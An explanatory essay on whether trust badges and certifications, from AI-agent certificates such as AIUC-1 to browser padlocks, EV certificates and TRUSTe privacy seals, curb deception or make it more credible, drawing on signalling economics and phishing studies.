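# AI safety certifications and trust badges: do they prevent deception or make it more credible?

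## What does a trust badge claim, and how could it help a deceiver?

A trust badge is a mark, readable by people or machines, that signifies that someone has checked a product, organisation, account or AI agent. Examples include the padlock that browsers used to show beside a web address, the tick next to a verified social-media account, the seal on an online shop's checkout page, and the certificate that a company can now obtain for an AI system. Badges exist because most people cannot do the checking themselves. A shopper cannot inspect a merchant's servers, and a firm buying an AI product rarely learns how the developer tested it.

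A badge makes everyone who holds it more credible, including a fraudulent operator or a developer who obtains one for an unsafe model. It can therefore make deception more convincing, even though it is intended to protect people. Badges may reduce deception in one market and increase it in another, depending on a few quantities, most of which are measurable in principle.

### One certificate and the parties behind it

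Suppose a retailer wants an AI agent (language-model software that acts on its own) to read customers' emails and issue refunds. Two vendors offer agents at similar prices, and both demonstrations go well. Both vendors are listed in a public registry, but only one listing carries a certification mark.

The retailer is imaginary, but the mark is real. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry non-profit, announced that firms in its registry could display an "AI Agent Trustmark" if they held a certificate called AIUC-1. The accounting firm KPMG holds the certificate for its own agent and names the AI companies Cursor, Harvey and Lovable among the other holders.

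*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) names the parties to such a scheme. An applicant seeks the certificate, an assessor examines what is to be certified, a certifier issues the certificate, and an audience relies on it. Somebody must also write the standard, and somebody may check the certifier. ISO, the international standards organisation, defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. In accreditation, another independent body confirms that the certifier is competent and follows international standards.

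In AIUC-1, one company fills most of these roles. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up, wrote the standard with help from a consortium of security specialists. It also runs the technical tests and issues the certificates. Schellman (2026), the first outside auditing firm in the scheme, collects evidence and writes reports. AIUC accredits the auditors, as the security executive Lenny Zeltser explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, and the vendor picks the auditor. AIUC also sells insurance that the certificate makes available. The vendor displays the mark, and the retailer relies on it. The retailer's customers in effect rely on it too, because the agent will read their emails, though they will probably never see the certificate.

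ISO/IEC 42001, ISO's standard for managing AI, divides the work among more organisations. ISO writes the standard but issues no certificates. Separate firms certify against it, and national accreditation bodies check those firms, although ISO notes that accreditation is not compulsory. ISO (2025) has since added ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the certifiers. Such checks are much less common outside management systems. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) called the quality of AI assurance services unclear. Certificates of competence in AI assurance existed, but none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. The government considered accrediting assurance firms but judged the market too immature.

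One company, AIUC, writes the standard, tests agents against it, certifies them and insures them. Zeltser compares this arrangement with credit ratings before 2008, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and ratings drifted upward. AIUC's founders answer that insurance gives the company a reason to be strict, because it loses money when a certified agent fails. This is a real incentive that most certifiers lack, but it applies only to losses that a policy covers, and nobody files a claim when an agent leaks the emails of people who never find out.

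### Four claims that one mark can blur

The word "certified" beside the agent's name could mean at least four different things, and a checker has to do different work for each.

| Claim | What the checker examines | What may still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Who operates this | Identity documents, company registers, control of a web address | The operator gave its real name and is dishonest |
| The connection is secure | Encryption between the user and the server | The server belongs to a thief |
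| A process was followed | Policies, records, the running of the organisation | Staff followed the process and the product is unsafe |
| The system behaves safely | The system's behaviour under test | It behaves differently outside the test |

Identity verification confirms who operates a service but not how the operator behaves. It can still be useful, because a buyer who knows the operator's name knows whom to sue. A secure connection keeps outsiders from reading or altering what two parties send each other, whether or not those parties are honest.

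The process and behaviour claims are easier to confuse, because a single certificate often contains some of each. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, not how any particular agent behaves. AIUC-1 covers both, through quarterly attack tests on the agent and a yearly review of operational, legal and technical controls. The marketing then fails to distinguish them. BSI, a large certification company, says on its product page *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* that the certificate helps demonstrate that agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough" for use in business. BSI itself audits governance, policies and operational controls. The claim is not false, because others do the adversarial testing, but a buyer who sees BSI's name next to it could easily think that BSI had tested the agent.

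Scope causes similar trouble. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the process begins with a decision about which agents to assess. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor chooses which agent, tools and data flows the certificate covers. The retailer would have to ask whether the agent on sale is the one that AIUC tested, running the same version of the model. Zeltser also warns that documentation alone can satisfy some of the standard's safety and social-impact controls. For those controls, a buyer may take the certificate as a claim about how the agent behaves when the auditor saw only documents.

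Over-reading means taking a badge to vouch for more than the checker examined. Readers can make this mistake even when the checker has made none. A false pass occurs when a dishonest or unsafe applicant obtains a badge, and the false-pass rate is the share of such applicants who obtain one. This is broader than what Cihon and colleagues call a false positive, where the certifier approves something that fails the written criteria. Suppose a swindler registers a company, gives a true name and passes an identity check. This is a false pass because the applicant is dishonest, but it isn't a false positive because the swindler met the identity criteria. For marks that attest only to identity or to a secure connection, the false-pass rate could approach 100% even if the checkers make no mistakes.

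Users' trust should be calibrated, meaning that it should rise and fall with a system's reliability. Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, take this idea from earlier research on automation and propose testing it by changing the quality of the underlying system, letting the display work as designed, and checking whether users' trust changes accordingly. They also explain why badges are prone to fail this test. People weigh evidence carefully when they are motivated and knowledgeable enough, and otherwise rely on rules of thumb. A regulator's certificate invokes the rule of following an authority, which serves people well when the authority has examined what they care about.

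This shortcut is also what makes badges attractive. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) showed 16 practitioners prototype labels for AI models, based on the energy labels of household appliances. The interviewees liked how little effort the labels took to read, and one said that a label led straight to a decision. Another approvingly compared it to shopping for a washing machine, and added, "if what it says is true". Sixteen interviews cannot establish how buyers in general behave, but they show that a label would lose most of its use if everyone had to investigate it before believing it.

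### Why a badge has to be harder for the dishonest to get

The economic case for certification starts from what happens without it. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) models a used-car market where sellers know the quality of each car but buyers know only the average. Quality ranges evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at 1.5 times that, so every car ought to change hands.

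At a price of 1, only owners whose cars are worth 1 or less will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody pays 1. Cutting the price does not help, because each cut leads the owners of the best remaining cars to withdraw them. At any price *p*, the average quality is *p*/2, which a buyer values at three-quarters of *p*. No trade takes place, although every trade would have left both sides better off. Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names, licensing, and the certification of skills as institutions that arise in response.

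A certificate fixes such a market only if it is harder for owners of bad cars to get than for owners of good ones. Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) is the classic statement of this condition. In its example, an employer cannot tell which applicants will produce 2 units of value and which will produce 1. Education costs the less productive applicants 1 per unit and the more productive ones 0.5, and it does not change anyone's output. Suppose the employer pays 2 to people with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive applicants would have to spend 1.5 to earn 1 more, so they don't enrol, while the more productive ones spend only 0.75 and do. The employer can then tell the groups apart, as it could with any threshold between 1 and 2 units. If the required education cost everyone 0.75, everyone would enrol and the employer would learn nothing from the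 diploma.

A trust badge costs dishonest vendors more than honest ones mainly because they are less likely to pass the assessment. Suppose each attempt costs $10,000. If honest vendors pass nine times in ten, a badge costs them about $11,000 on average. If dishonest vendors pass one time in ten and can keep trying, theirs costs $100,000 on average. Many frauds would earn less than that, although a big one would earn more. If a weaker check let dishonest vendors pass eight times in ten, their average cost would fall to $12,500 at the same fee, and buyers could learn almost nothing from the badge about whether a vendor is honest.

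So expense alone is a poor safeguard. Liao and Sundar recommend that the industry favour "expensive" cues, such as certification by established review boards, because a deceiver will find them costly to fake. They concede that this may squeeze out small companies. A flat fee also favours wealthier applicants, and a fraudster who expects large takings can pay it more easily than an honest start-up. A badge is informative only to the extent that it costs dishonest applicants more than honest ones.

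Spence added in a footnote that a signal may distinguish people by one ability but not another, because it can be harder to send for those who lack the first but not for those who lack the second. The same holds for the four claims. Proving a legal identity is harder for someone using a false name, but having an unsafe product doesn't make it harder for a well-known company.

Certification can come close to this ideal in practice. Kido and Ohtsubo (2026), in *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms*, analysed 960,029 eBay listings of Pokémon cards. Some sellers paid an independent company to grade a card's condition, some graded it themselves for free, and most made no claim about it. A good reputation let sellers charge more for cards they had graded themselves but not for independently graded cards, which fits the idea that buyers believed the certificate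 regardless of who was selling. Sellers with weaker reputations and more valuable cards were the most likely to use independent grading.

In their signalling model of these patterns, Kido and Ohtsubo assume that low-quality cards never pass grading, but they do not measure the false-pass rate. That simplification may be tolerable for a card, which an expert can examine by hand and which stays the same afterwards, but an AI agent changes whenever its developer updates the model or connects a new tool.

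### When badges reduce deception

A small model shows how much depends on the false-pass rate. It is an illustration constructed for the purpose, and its numbers are invented. Let *b* be the false-pass rate. Let *f0* be the share of people whom a deceiver fools in a world without badges. Once badges are common, a deceiver who has one fools a share *f1*, and a deceiver who lacks one fools a share *f2*. Every deceiver applies for a badge, and all of them reach equally many people. Badges then reduce deception when

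*b* · *f1* + (1 − *b*) · *f2* < *f0*.

The left side is the average share fooled once badges exist. Rearranging shows that, if *f1* exceeds *f2*, the false-pass rate *b* must stay below (*f0* − *f2*) / (*f1* − *f2*) for the scheme to help.

In a hypothetical case, 100 deceivers each approach 1,000 people. Without badges, they fool 20% (*f0*), or 20,000 people. Once badges are introduced, a deceiver who has one fools 50% (*f1*), and a deceiver without one fools only 10% (*f2*), because people have learned to be wary of operators who lack a badge. If the false-pass rate is 10%, the ten deceivers with badges fool 5,000 people and the other ninety fool 9,000. The total falls from 20,000 to 14,000, even though each deceiver with a badge fools two and a half times as many people as before. The scheme breaks even at a false-pass rate of 25%, and above that rate it produces more victims than it prevents.

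This result depends heavily on people being wary of a missing badge. Studies of browser security indicators have found that many users don't notice when an indicator is missing. If nobody noticed a missing badge, *f2* would stay at 20%. The ninety without badges would then fool 18,000 people and the ten with badges would still fool 5,000, for a total of 23,000. The break-even rate would drop to zero, because a perfect scheme would leave the harm unchanged and every false pass would add to it.

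| False-pass rate | Average fooled if people distrust operators without a badge (*f2* = 10%) | Average fooled if nobody notices a missing badge (*f2* = 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 20% |
| 10% | 14% | 23% |
| 25% | 20% | 27.5% |
| 50% | 30% | 35% |

A scheme in the right-hand column can make up for the extra victims only by driving deceivers out of the market. At a false-pass rate of 10%, it must deter about 13% of them to get back to 20,000 victims, assuming those who leave are typical of the whole group. Each deceiver with a badge fools 500 people and each one without fools 200, so deterring six who would have received a badge has the same effect as deterring fifteen who would not. The clumsier frauds would probably give up first. Deterrence also works only on people who know they are deceiving, so it won't stop a developer who sincerely believes an unsafe model is safe from applying.

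Besides inattention, *f2* might stay high because ignoring a missing badge can be sensible. Suppose 50 of 1,000 vendors are dishonest, and 5 of those 50 hold a badge. If 90% of the honest vendors also have one, 140 vendors lack it and 45 of these, or 32%, are dishonest, so a buyer has good reason to be suspicious. If only 20% of the honest vendors have one, 805 vendors lack it and 5.6% of these are dishonest, barely more than the 5% in the whole market. When few vendors hold a voluntary badge, buyers have almost no reason to avoid those without it. Only 4% of the listings that Kido and Ohtsubo studied carried an independent grade.

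Buyers who read too much into a badge raise *f1*, the share of buyers fooled by a deceiver who has one. If buyers understood exactly what the badge covered, that share might be 30% instead of 50%. With wary buyers (*f2* at 10%), this would raise the tolerable false-pass rate from 25% to 50%, so clear wording can make up for a good deal of imperfect checking. These figures assume that a badge doesn't change how many people a deceiver reaches, but registries and marketplaces exist to steer customers toward certified sellers. If a badge doubles a deceiver's reach and *f1* stays at 50%, the tolerable rate falls from 25% to about 11%.

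The model treats *b* as fixed, but in reality somebody chooses it. *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin, 2025) models a platform that labels sellers good or bad and earns a commission on each sale. Buyers know the error rates and respond rationally, so they don't trust a label more than they should. Even so, when accuracy costs the platform nothing, its revenue rises with the share of bad sellers it labels good, because those sellers then make more sales. This holds only up to a limit, beyond which trust collapses and nobody buys. With the paper's example values, the limit is a false-pass rate of about 46% for a platform that labels every good seller correctly. But if the platform can set its own commission, its most profitable choice may be to pay for an accurate system.

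The arithmetic leaves out several things. It counts victims but not the size of their losses, though an agent with access to a company's bank account can do more damage than one that writes product descriptions. It assumes that every deceiver applies, but some won't, and others may be more eager to apply than honest firms are. That greater eagerness among deceivers is called adverse selection, and it occurred in the market for website seals. The arithmetic also ignores the possibility that certification improves applicants. Cihon and colleagues cite studies in which companies certified to ISO 14001, an environmental standard, were more likely to have environmental management practices, and those practices were associated with better environmental performance. These are correlations, and conscientious firms may be more likely to seek certification.

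The largest omission by far is the benefit to honest parties whom people wrongly distrust. Akerlof argued that dishonesty does harm by driving away legitimate business as well as by cheating buyers. The scheme that raised the number of victims from 20,000 to 23,000 might include 1,900 honest vendors who also approach 1,000 people each. If certification lowers the share of people who wrongly refuse them from 30% to 25%, another 95,000 people get a product worth having. That justifies 3,000 more victims if being deceived does less than about 32 times as much harm as an honest deal does good, which is plausible for trading cards and much less so for an agent with access to a hospital's records.

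Newcomers stand to gain the most from certification. When Kido and Ohtsubo extended their model to repeated sales, sellers who started without a reputation and had no access to certification could not build one, because buyers discounted their claims and they had little to lose by lying. Certification let the honest ones build a reputation, after which buyers would believe their claims. The eBay data do not test this prediction because they do not follow individual sellers over time.

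## Did browser padlocks and company-name certificates protect people from fake sites?

For more than two decades, web browsers showed a padlock when a connection was encrypted. For about half of that time, they also showed the verified legal names of some companies. Security trainers taught people to look for the padlock, and the company names were partly meant to prevent phishing, where criminals imitate a real site to steal passwords or card numbers. Researchers have tested both marks in laboratories, in surveys and on millions of Chrome users, so there is better evidence about them than about most trust badges.

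### What the two marks certified

A site that uses HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic, sends the browser a certificate issued by an organisation called a certificate authority. For the most common kind, a domain-validated certificate, the authority checks only that the applicant controls the web address, for instance by sending an email to the domain. The padlock therefore meant that the browser had an encrypted connection to whoever controlled that web address. A thief who controlled paypa1.com, with the numeral 1 in place of the final letter, could get the same padlock as paypal.com.

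An Extended Validation (EV) certificate added a legal identity. According to *Understanding the Role of Extended Validation Certificates in Internet Abuse* (Saltaformaggio and Konte, 2019), the certificate authority confirms that the company is registered and active, has existed for three years or can supply further documents, has a real address and telephone number, and owns the domain. Someone then phones the applicant. The process takes days or weeks. Once a site had the certificate, browsers would show the company's legal name next to the web address, often in green.

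EV verifies a company's identity. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) points out that it was never intended to verify that a company is law-abiding or safe to deal with. Legal names could also confuse people, as when visitors to Mint, a personal-finance site, saw "Intuit Inc." When EV was new, sole traders and partnerships could not obtain it, so a missing company name was a poor reason to distrust a small business.

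### Few people reacted when a mark was missing

In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007) removed security marks during real log-ins. They gave 67 customers of one bank, nearly all students, a series of online-banking tasks, which each did in a private room at Harvard. Of the 67, 28 used their own accounts. The rest played a role with a test account, and 20 of these role-players also read that their character worried about password security. After one normal log-in, a program on the laptop began to simulate signs of an attack. It first removed the padlock and the "https". On the next task, it also removed a picture that each customer had chosen to recognise the bank's genuine site. On the last task, it replaced the password page with a full-page warning about the site's certificate.

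All 63 participants whose behaviour the researchers could verify typed their passwords when the padlock was missing, including 27 using their own accounts. When the picture was missing, 58 of 60 still typed their passwords, although the bank had repeatedly told customers not to. The warning page stopped 27 of 57 participants, including 14 of the 22 using their own accounts, who were more careful at this step than the role-players.

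Everyone saw the clues in the same order, so the two earlier clues may have made people suspicious before they saw the warning. The experiment therefore can't show how much better the warning worked than the missing padlock. Schechter and colleagues also caution that customers who had learned to look for a picture may have paid less attention to the padlock. Even so, none of the 63 participants reacted when the padlock disappeared, so probably no more than a few percent of such customers would.

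One participant clicked through an accurate warning, then saw the correct picture, trusted it over the warning, and entered the password. Banks had encouraged customers to trust these pictures too much. Bank of America told customers that if they recognised their picture, they would "know for sure" that the site was genuine. But an attacker positioned between the customer and the bank could fetch the picture and display it.

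The first test of EV took place in September 2006, as it was being introduced. In *An Evaluation of Extended Validation and Picture-in-Picture Phishing Attacks*, Jackson, Simon and colleagues (2007) had 27 people explore the real sites of PayPal and Bank of the West, then judge whether 12 pages were genuine or fake. One group saw EV's green address bar on the real sites, a second saw it after reading part of the browser's help file, and a third never saw it. Some fakes had lookalike addresses such as bankofthevvest.com, with two v's in place of the w. Others displayed a picture of an entire browser window, including the address bar, inside the web page.

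The green bar made no detectable difference to people who had not read the help file. Those who had read it were better at recognizing an odd-looking PayPal page as genuine, but they were also more likely than the control group to accept the fake windows. The help file described the browser's phishing warnings as well as EV, and several readers expected a warning on every fake. When none appeared, they ignored the missing green bar.

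The study split 27 people into three groups, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit from EV, and the harm from the help file was only just statistically significant (p = 0.042). Hallam-Baker (2007), who worked for the certificate seller VeriSign, replied that the results counted against the way one browser displayed EV, but not against the idea of EV certificates.

Twelve years later, Thompson and colleagues at Google tested a newer display on a much larger scale. For two weeks in January 2019, Chrome hid the company name from 1% of its users and kept it for another 1%, which put millions of users in each group. People who couldn't see the name submitted forms at almost the same rate as people who could (43.49% of page loads against 43.45%). They were also about as willing to let Chrome fill in a saved credit card and stayed on the pages for about as long. On one of the twenty most-visited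 EV sites, users made about four fewer visits each when the name was hidden. No other difference between the groups on an individual site was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

However, the users in this experiment were all on real sites at the right addresses, so continuing was the correct decision. The experiment shows how people would treat a copy that looked perfect except for the missing company name. It can't rule out that a missing name would make someone look more closely at a strange address.

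Google's surveys suggest that people would often miss a fake site even on a second look. In one survey, 1,180 Americans saw a Google log-in page at an address belonging to tinyurl.com, and 85% identified the site as Google. Seven ways of formatting the address made no significant difference to how comfortable people felt about logging in. In another survey, respondents saw a PayPal or HSBC log-in page with the wrong country code, such as Russia's, next to the company name. No more than 8% of respondents in any group mentioned it.

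### People who do look at the padlock expect too much of it

More worryingly, many people misunderstood the padlock. For *It builds trust with the customers* (2022), von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark asked 1,880 American Chrome users what it meant. Only 11% thought that it referred solely to the security of the connection. Another 59% included that meaning among others, and 30% left it out. About half of all respondents thought the padlock meant it was safe to enter data on the site. The total of 89% with misconceptions reflects a strict standard, because it includes people who knew the right answer but added a wrong one.

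The same respondents judged a mock-up of an unfamiliar online shop. When it showed a padlock, 74% said they would probably continue with their order, compared with 50% when nothing replaced it. Only about a quarter of the people who saw no padlock mentioned its absence. Of those who did, 17% would have continued, compared with 61% of the others.

This appears to contradict the bank study, in which nobody stopped, but the difference is probably due to the task. The survey asked people to rate an unknown shop's trustworthiness and security, which prompted them to look for clues, whereas the bank customers were trying to find out when they had last logged in. The survey also recorded intentions, which people could state without consequence. But shoppers do sometimes wonder whether an unknown site is genuine, and a padlock would then reassure many of them for no good reason.

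The most direct evidence that the padlock helped criminals comes from an experiment by Ma and colleagues, which von Zezschwitz and colleagues summarise. More participants clicked on phishing links, or entered passwords on phishing sites, when the browser showed signs of HTTPS. In the break-even model's terms, the padlock raised the share of people a badged deceiver fools. The bank study suggests that a missing padlock did little to protect anyone.

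### How phishing sites came to carry valid padlocks

This mattered more because criminals could easily get padlocks, though few did at first. According to the *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 3rd Quarter 2017* from the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, almost a quarter of 54,631 phishing sites used HTTPS, up from less than 3% a year earlier. Those figures came from the security firm PhishLabs, which reported 58% for early 2019 in *More Than Half of Phishing Sites Use HTTPS*. At the end of 2020, when only about two-thirds of all websites used encryption by default, the share of phishing sites using HTTPS reached 84%, according to APWG's *Phishing Attacks Double in 2020 and October Shatters All-Time Monthly Records*. It was 82% in the second quarter of 2021.

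PhishLabs gave two reasons for the rise. Domain-validated certificates had become free and easy for anyone to get, and browsers had begun to warn users about sites without one. Both changes were meant to spread encryption among honest sites, and they did. But the same automatic process worked just as well for criminals, because the owner of a phishing site really does control its address.

In June 2019 the FBI advised people not to trust a website just because it had a lock icon or "https" in the address bar (*Cyber Actors Exploit 'Secure' Websites In Phishing Campaigns*). The FBI acknowledged that security training had focused on teaching people to look for that icon, and warned that criminals were "banking on" the resulting trust.

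By 2026, having a certificate was almost no evidence that a site was honest. *PhiShark2026* (Çolhak, Demirkıran and colleagues, 2026) reports certificate data for 95.4% of 33,387 scans of phishing sites made between April and August, and for 98.6% of 34,115 scans of apparently harmless sites. On these figures, finding a certificate lowers the odds that a site is phishing by about 3%. Data were missing for 4.6% of the phishing scans and 1.4% of the others, so finding no certificate roughly triples the odds, though some of those gaps may be failed scans.

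The other details in a certificate aren't much more useful for spotting fake sites. *TLS Certificate and Domain Feature Analysis of Phishing Domains* (Pelekoudas, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) compared phishing sites in Denmark's .dk namespace with popular sites and with little-visited ones. No single feature, such as the certificate's issuer, how long it was valid or which details were missing, reliably distinguished the phishing sites. Many of them resembled the little-visited sites, so a rule strict enough to catch them would also catch small, honest sites.

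The age of a web address is a far better guide to whether a site is fake. Among sites with their own domain and a known registration date, Çolhak and colleagues found that 21% of the phishing domains were at most a week old, while 91.5% of the harmless ones were more than five years old. The harmless sample came from a ranking of well-linked domains, which favours established sites, so the true difference is probably smaller. But age meets the requirement for a signal in Spence's model, because waiting five years is much harder for a criminal whose sites soon end up on blocklists than for a shop.

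### Criminals rarely held EV certificates, and it hardly mattered

EV certificates excluded criminals much more reliably than the padlock did. Of 53,189 certificates on phishing sites in APWG's *Phishing Attacks Rise in the Third Quarter of 2020*, 91.3% were domain-validated and 0.1% were EV. For the first quarter of 2021, PhishLabs' *Breaking Down Phishing Site TLDs and Certificate Abuse in Q1* reported only 11 phishing sites with EV certificates, all of them legitimate sites that attackers had hacked. In the following quarter, PhishLabs found two more hacked sites with EV certificates and no EV certificate that an attacker had obtained directly, according to APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2021*.

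Certificate sellers took such figures as a reason to keep the company name on display. Saltaformaggio and Konte, at Georgia Tech, checked about 2.6 million domains with EV certificates against blocklists, records of malware traffic and posts from criminal forums. They found 382 matches and concluded that browsers should generally err on the side of trusting sites with EV. Sectigo, a large certificate seller, sponsored the work and publicised it under the title *Study Finds 99 Percent Probability That Websites With Company Branded Address Bars Represent a Legitimate Domain*. In Sectigo's podcast *Root Causes 32* (2019), the hosts called it paradoxical that browsers were removing EV information just as research showed that EV sites were so rarely involved in crime.

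The study's evidence doesn't fully support its conclusion. The paper puts the chance of abuse below 0.013%, but 382 in 2.6 million is 0.015%, so the statistical test contains an error. More seriously, the researchers report no comparable figure for sites without EV. Most ordinary websites don't appear on blocklists either, so the low number alone can't show that EV sites are safer. Some matches also aren't evidence of wrongdoing by the certificate holder. One was a Bank of Montreal recruitment site, which the researchers regard as a target of fraud.

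The phishing counts are better evidence. They suggest that very few criminals obtained EV certificates, but they can't show how many would have succeeded had they tried. Thompson and colleagues report that one researcher registered a company called "Identity Verified" and obtained an EV certificate in that name. Another got one for a "Stripe, Inc." that was incorporated in a different US state from the payments company and had no connection with it. Attackers could apparently have put a misleading name in the address bar too, but they had little reason to when a free certificate worked about as well.

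The sellers were therefore right that a site with a company name was likely to be honest, but the browser makers were also right that people hardly behaved differently when the name was missing. EV thus came close to the case in the break-even model where even a strict check prevents little harm, because people don't notice a missing badge.

In September 2019 Chrome moved the company name out of the address bar and into a panel that opens on a click. In September 2023 it replaced the padlock with an icon of two sliders that resembles a settings button. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues had tested that icon in their survey. Fewer people clicked on it than on the padlock to learn about a site's security (40% against 50%), but it also didn't imply that the site was safe.

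The change may have cost honest shops some sales. In the same survey, 53% of people who saw the new icon would have continued with their order, compared with 74% of those who saw the padlock. This gap may narrow as people get used to every site looking the same, and some of the lost confidence was unfounded anyway. But a genuine, little-known shop still loses a sale when a customer leaves because the familiar icon is gone.

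### Enforcement and warnings did more than approval

Encryption itself has been a success, and it protects people whether or not they know what a padlock is. Browser makers spread it by putting pressure on websites: since July 2018, for example, Chrome has labelled every unencrypted page "Not secure". A shop that would never have bought a certificate to earn a padlock had good reason to install a free one to avoid that label. (Browser makers have similar power over certificate authorities, which they can simply stop trusting.)

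Warnings also seem to affect users more than marks of approval do. In Jackson and colleagues' study, lookalike sites fooled people 48% of the time when the browser showed no warning and 11% of the time when it showed a yellow "suspicious page" notice. When the browser blocked a page outright, nobody judged it genuine. The first comparison is flawed because the fakes with the notice all imitated PayPal, which most participants had used, while the fakes without it imitated Bank of the West, which none had heard of. Familiarity may account for part of the gap, although people with PayPal accounts were no better at judging the PayPal pages.

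Thompson and colleagues concluded from their own results and earlier work that browsers should favour active warnings over passive signs of approval. They note that redesigned certificate warnings had led more users to turn back, whereas redesigns of EV had made the display easier to notice or understand without helping people detect attacks. A warning requires no prior knowledge because it appears at the moment of danger and interrupts the user. A missing padlock helps only users who remember that there should be one, notice that it isn't there, and work out what that means while busy with another task.

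Warnings can't protect people unless somebody has first detected the danger. The help-file readers who expected a warning on every fake were easier to fool when none appeared. In the padlock survey, 6% of people gave the absence of a warning as a reason for confidence. People may also stop heeding warnings they see too often. Schechter and colleagues raised this possibility about their own results, because few of their participants had seen such a page before.

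### European law brings the company name back

The European Union, by contrast, requires browsers to recognise qualified website authentication certificates, or QWACs, and to display their identity data in a user-friendly way. The requirement comes from a 2024 amendment to eIDAS, the EU's law on electronic identification. A QWAC is much like an EV certificate, but an EU member state supervises its issuer. Lawmakers wanted people to be able to see which legal person is behind a website and to have a legally reliable basis for trusting that information.

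Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, campaigned against the proposal in 2023, and hundreds of security researchers signed an open letter criticising it. Their main concern was control over the list of trusted certificate issuers, for which browser makers set their own requirements. The critics argued that if the law forced browser makers to accept any issuer a government had approved, a government could use a compliant issuer to impersonate websites and read people's traffic, and browser makers could do little to stop it. The final text partly addresses this concern. Browser makers can still choose how they secure domains and encrypt traffic, and they may take precautionary measures against a certificate when they have substantiated concerns about a security breach.

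The regulation came into force in May 2024. ETSI, a European standards body, has since specified a design in which a site encrypts its traffic with an ordinary certificate and uses a separate QWAC to prove its identity. A browser can then show the company's name without relying on the QWAC's issuer to protect the connection. This eases the interception problem but doesn't make users more likely to notice the name. As of 2026, European law calls for a display much like the one Chrome dropped in 2019. Unless browsers find a far more noticeable design, Google's field experiment is the best available guide to how the display will affect phishing.

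The case for QWACs is stronger when software checks them. Under EU payment rules, a firm that wants access to a customer's bank account can use a QWAC to identify itself to the bank, and the bank's systems can refuse any connection without proper identification. The software makes this check every time and applies the same rule whenever a certificate is missing.

### Which lessons apply to AI marks

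Buyers of AI systems can be more like the bank's software than its customers. A retailer choosing a refund agent may have purchasing rules that exclude every vendor without a certificate, whether or not any individual notices that it's missing. The retailer may also spend weeks on the decision, and it can read what the certificate covers and try the product. In Jackson and colleagues' study, only three people caught all of the fake browser windows, and two of them did it by trying features, such as right-clicking, that the fakes couldn't reproduce.

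The browser studies tested members of the public, most of them for a few minutes, so they are weak evidence about professionals, but they give some reason to doubt that extra detail is enough. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues showed respondents the panel behind the padlock, which said only that the connection was secure. Respondents became more willing to buy from the shop, although they had learned nothing new about it. One of Jackson and colleagues' participants opened a site's certificate details without checking the address bar and fell for bankofthevvest.com, because the two v's looked like a "w" in the details window's font. A purchasing manager who opens an AI certificate and finds a list of controls could likewise be reassured without learning whether anyone tested the agent being sold.

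Making AI marks easy to get will probably have similar effects to making website certificates easy to get. If a developer can earn a mark through an automatic check that any applicant passes, dishonest developers will earn it too, and faster as buyers come to expect it. Browser warnings may be harder to adapt to AI. People often report phishing sites within days, and a browser can then block them for everyone. An unsafe AI system may work well for months before it fails, so nobody may know to block it until it has caused harm.

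The retailer's customers take no part in the purchase and will be thinking about a refund. If a mark beside the chat window disappears, they are about as likely to notice as the bank customers at Harvard were.

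## Why have dishonest firms been able to obtain certification seals?

Criminals could easily get browser padlocks because nobody was trying to keep them out, but the organisations that issued web seals promised to review each applicant. From the late 1990s, an online business could pay for a review of its privacy practices and then show a seal on its registration and checkout pages. TRUSTe issued the best-known seal in the United States. Microsoft displayed it at the top of its privacy page, and eBay showed it to everyone who registered. In 1999 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, endorsed such seals as an alternative to comprehensive privacy regulation.

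### Sites with the TRUSTe seal were worse than average

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, examined about half a million of the most-visited websites, using data on their behavior from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited sites automatically. The software entered a new email address in each form it found and counted the messages that followed. It also installed sites' programs on virtual computers to scan for spyware, and looked for scams and links to other bad sites. Edelman disclosed serving on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

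| Sites | Untrustworthy | Trustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 50 | 874 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 13,148 | 515,309 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 3 | 284 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine privacy seal | 13,196 | 515,898 | 2.5% |

The odds that a site was untrustworthy were about 1 to 17 if it had the TRUSTe seal and about 1 to 39 if it didn't. Seeing the seal should therefore have more than doubled a reader's estimate of the odds that a site was untrustworthy. Most sites with the seal were still trustworthy, so it was only a mild warning sign. A missing seal was almost no evidence about a site either way, because so few sites had one.

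Edelman shows that a seal is useful only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe's seal failed this test because, although only 0.38% of untrustworthy sites held it, an even smaller share of trustworthy sites did (0.17%).

The raw comparison may be unfair to TRUSTe. Busy commercial sites may be more likely to buy a seal and also more likely to fail SiteAdvisor's tests, because they have more forms and downloads to test. When Edelman controlled for traffic and the type of web address (.com, .org or other), the gap narrowed but remained highly significant. When Edelman kept only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, the estimated effect was about half as large as without controls, and the evidence for it was weaker (p < 0.05). So part of the doubling probably reflects the kinds of business that buy seals. Someone choosing between two shops with sign-up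 forms should have treated a seal as only slight evidence against a shop.

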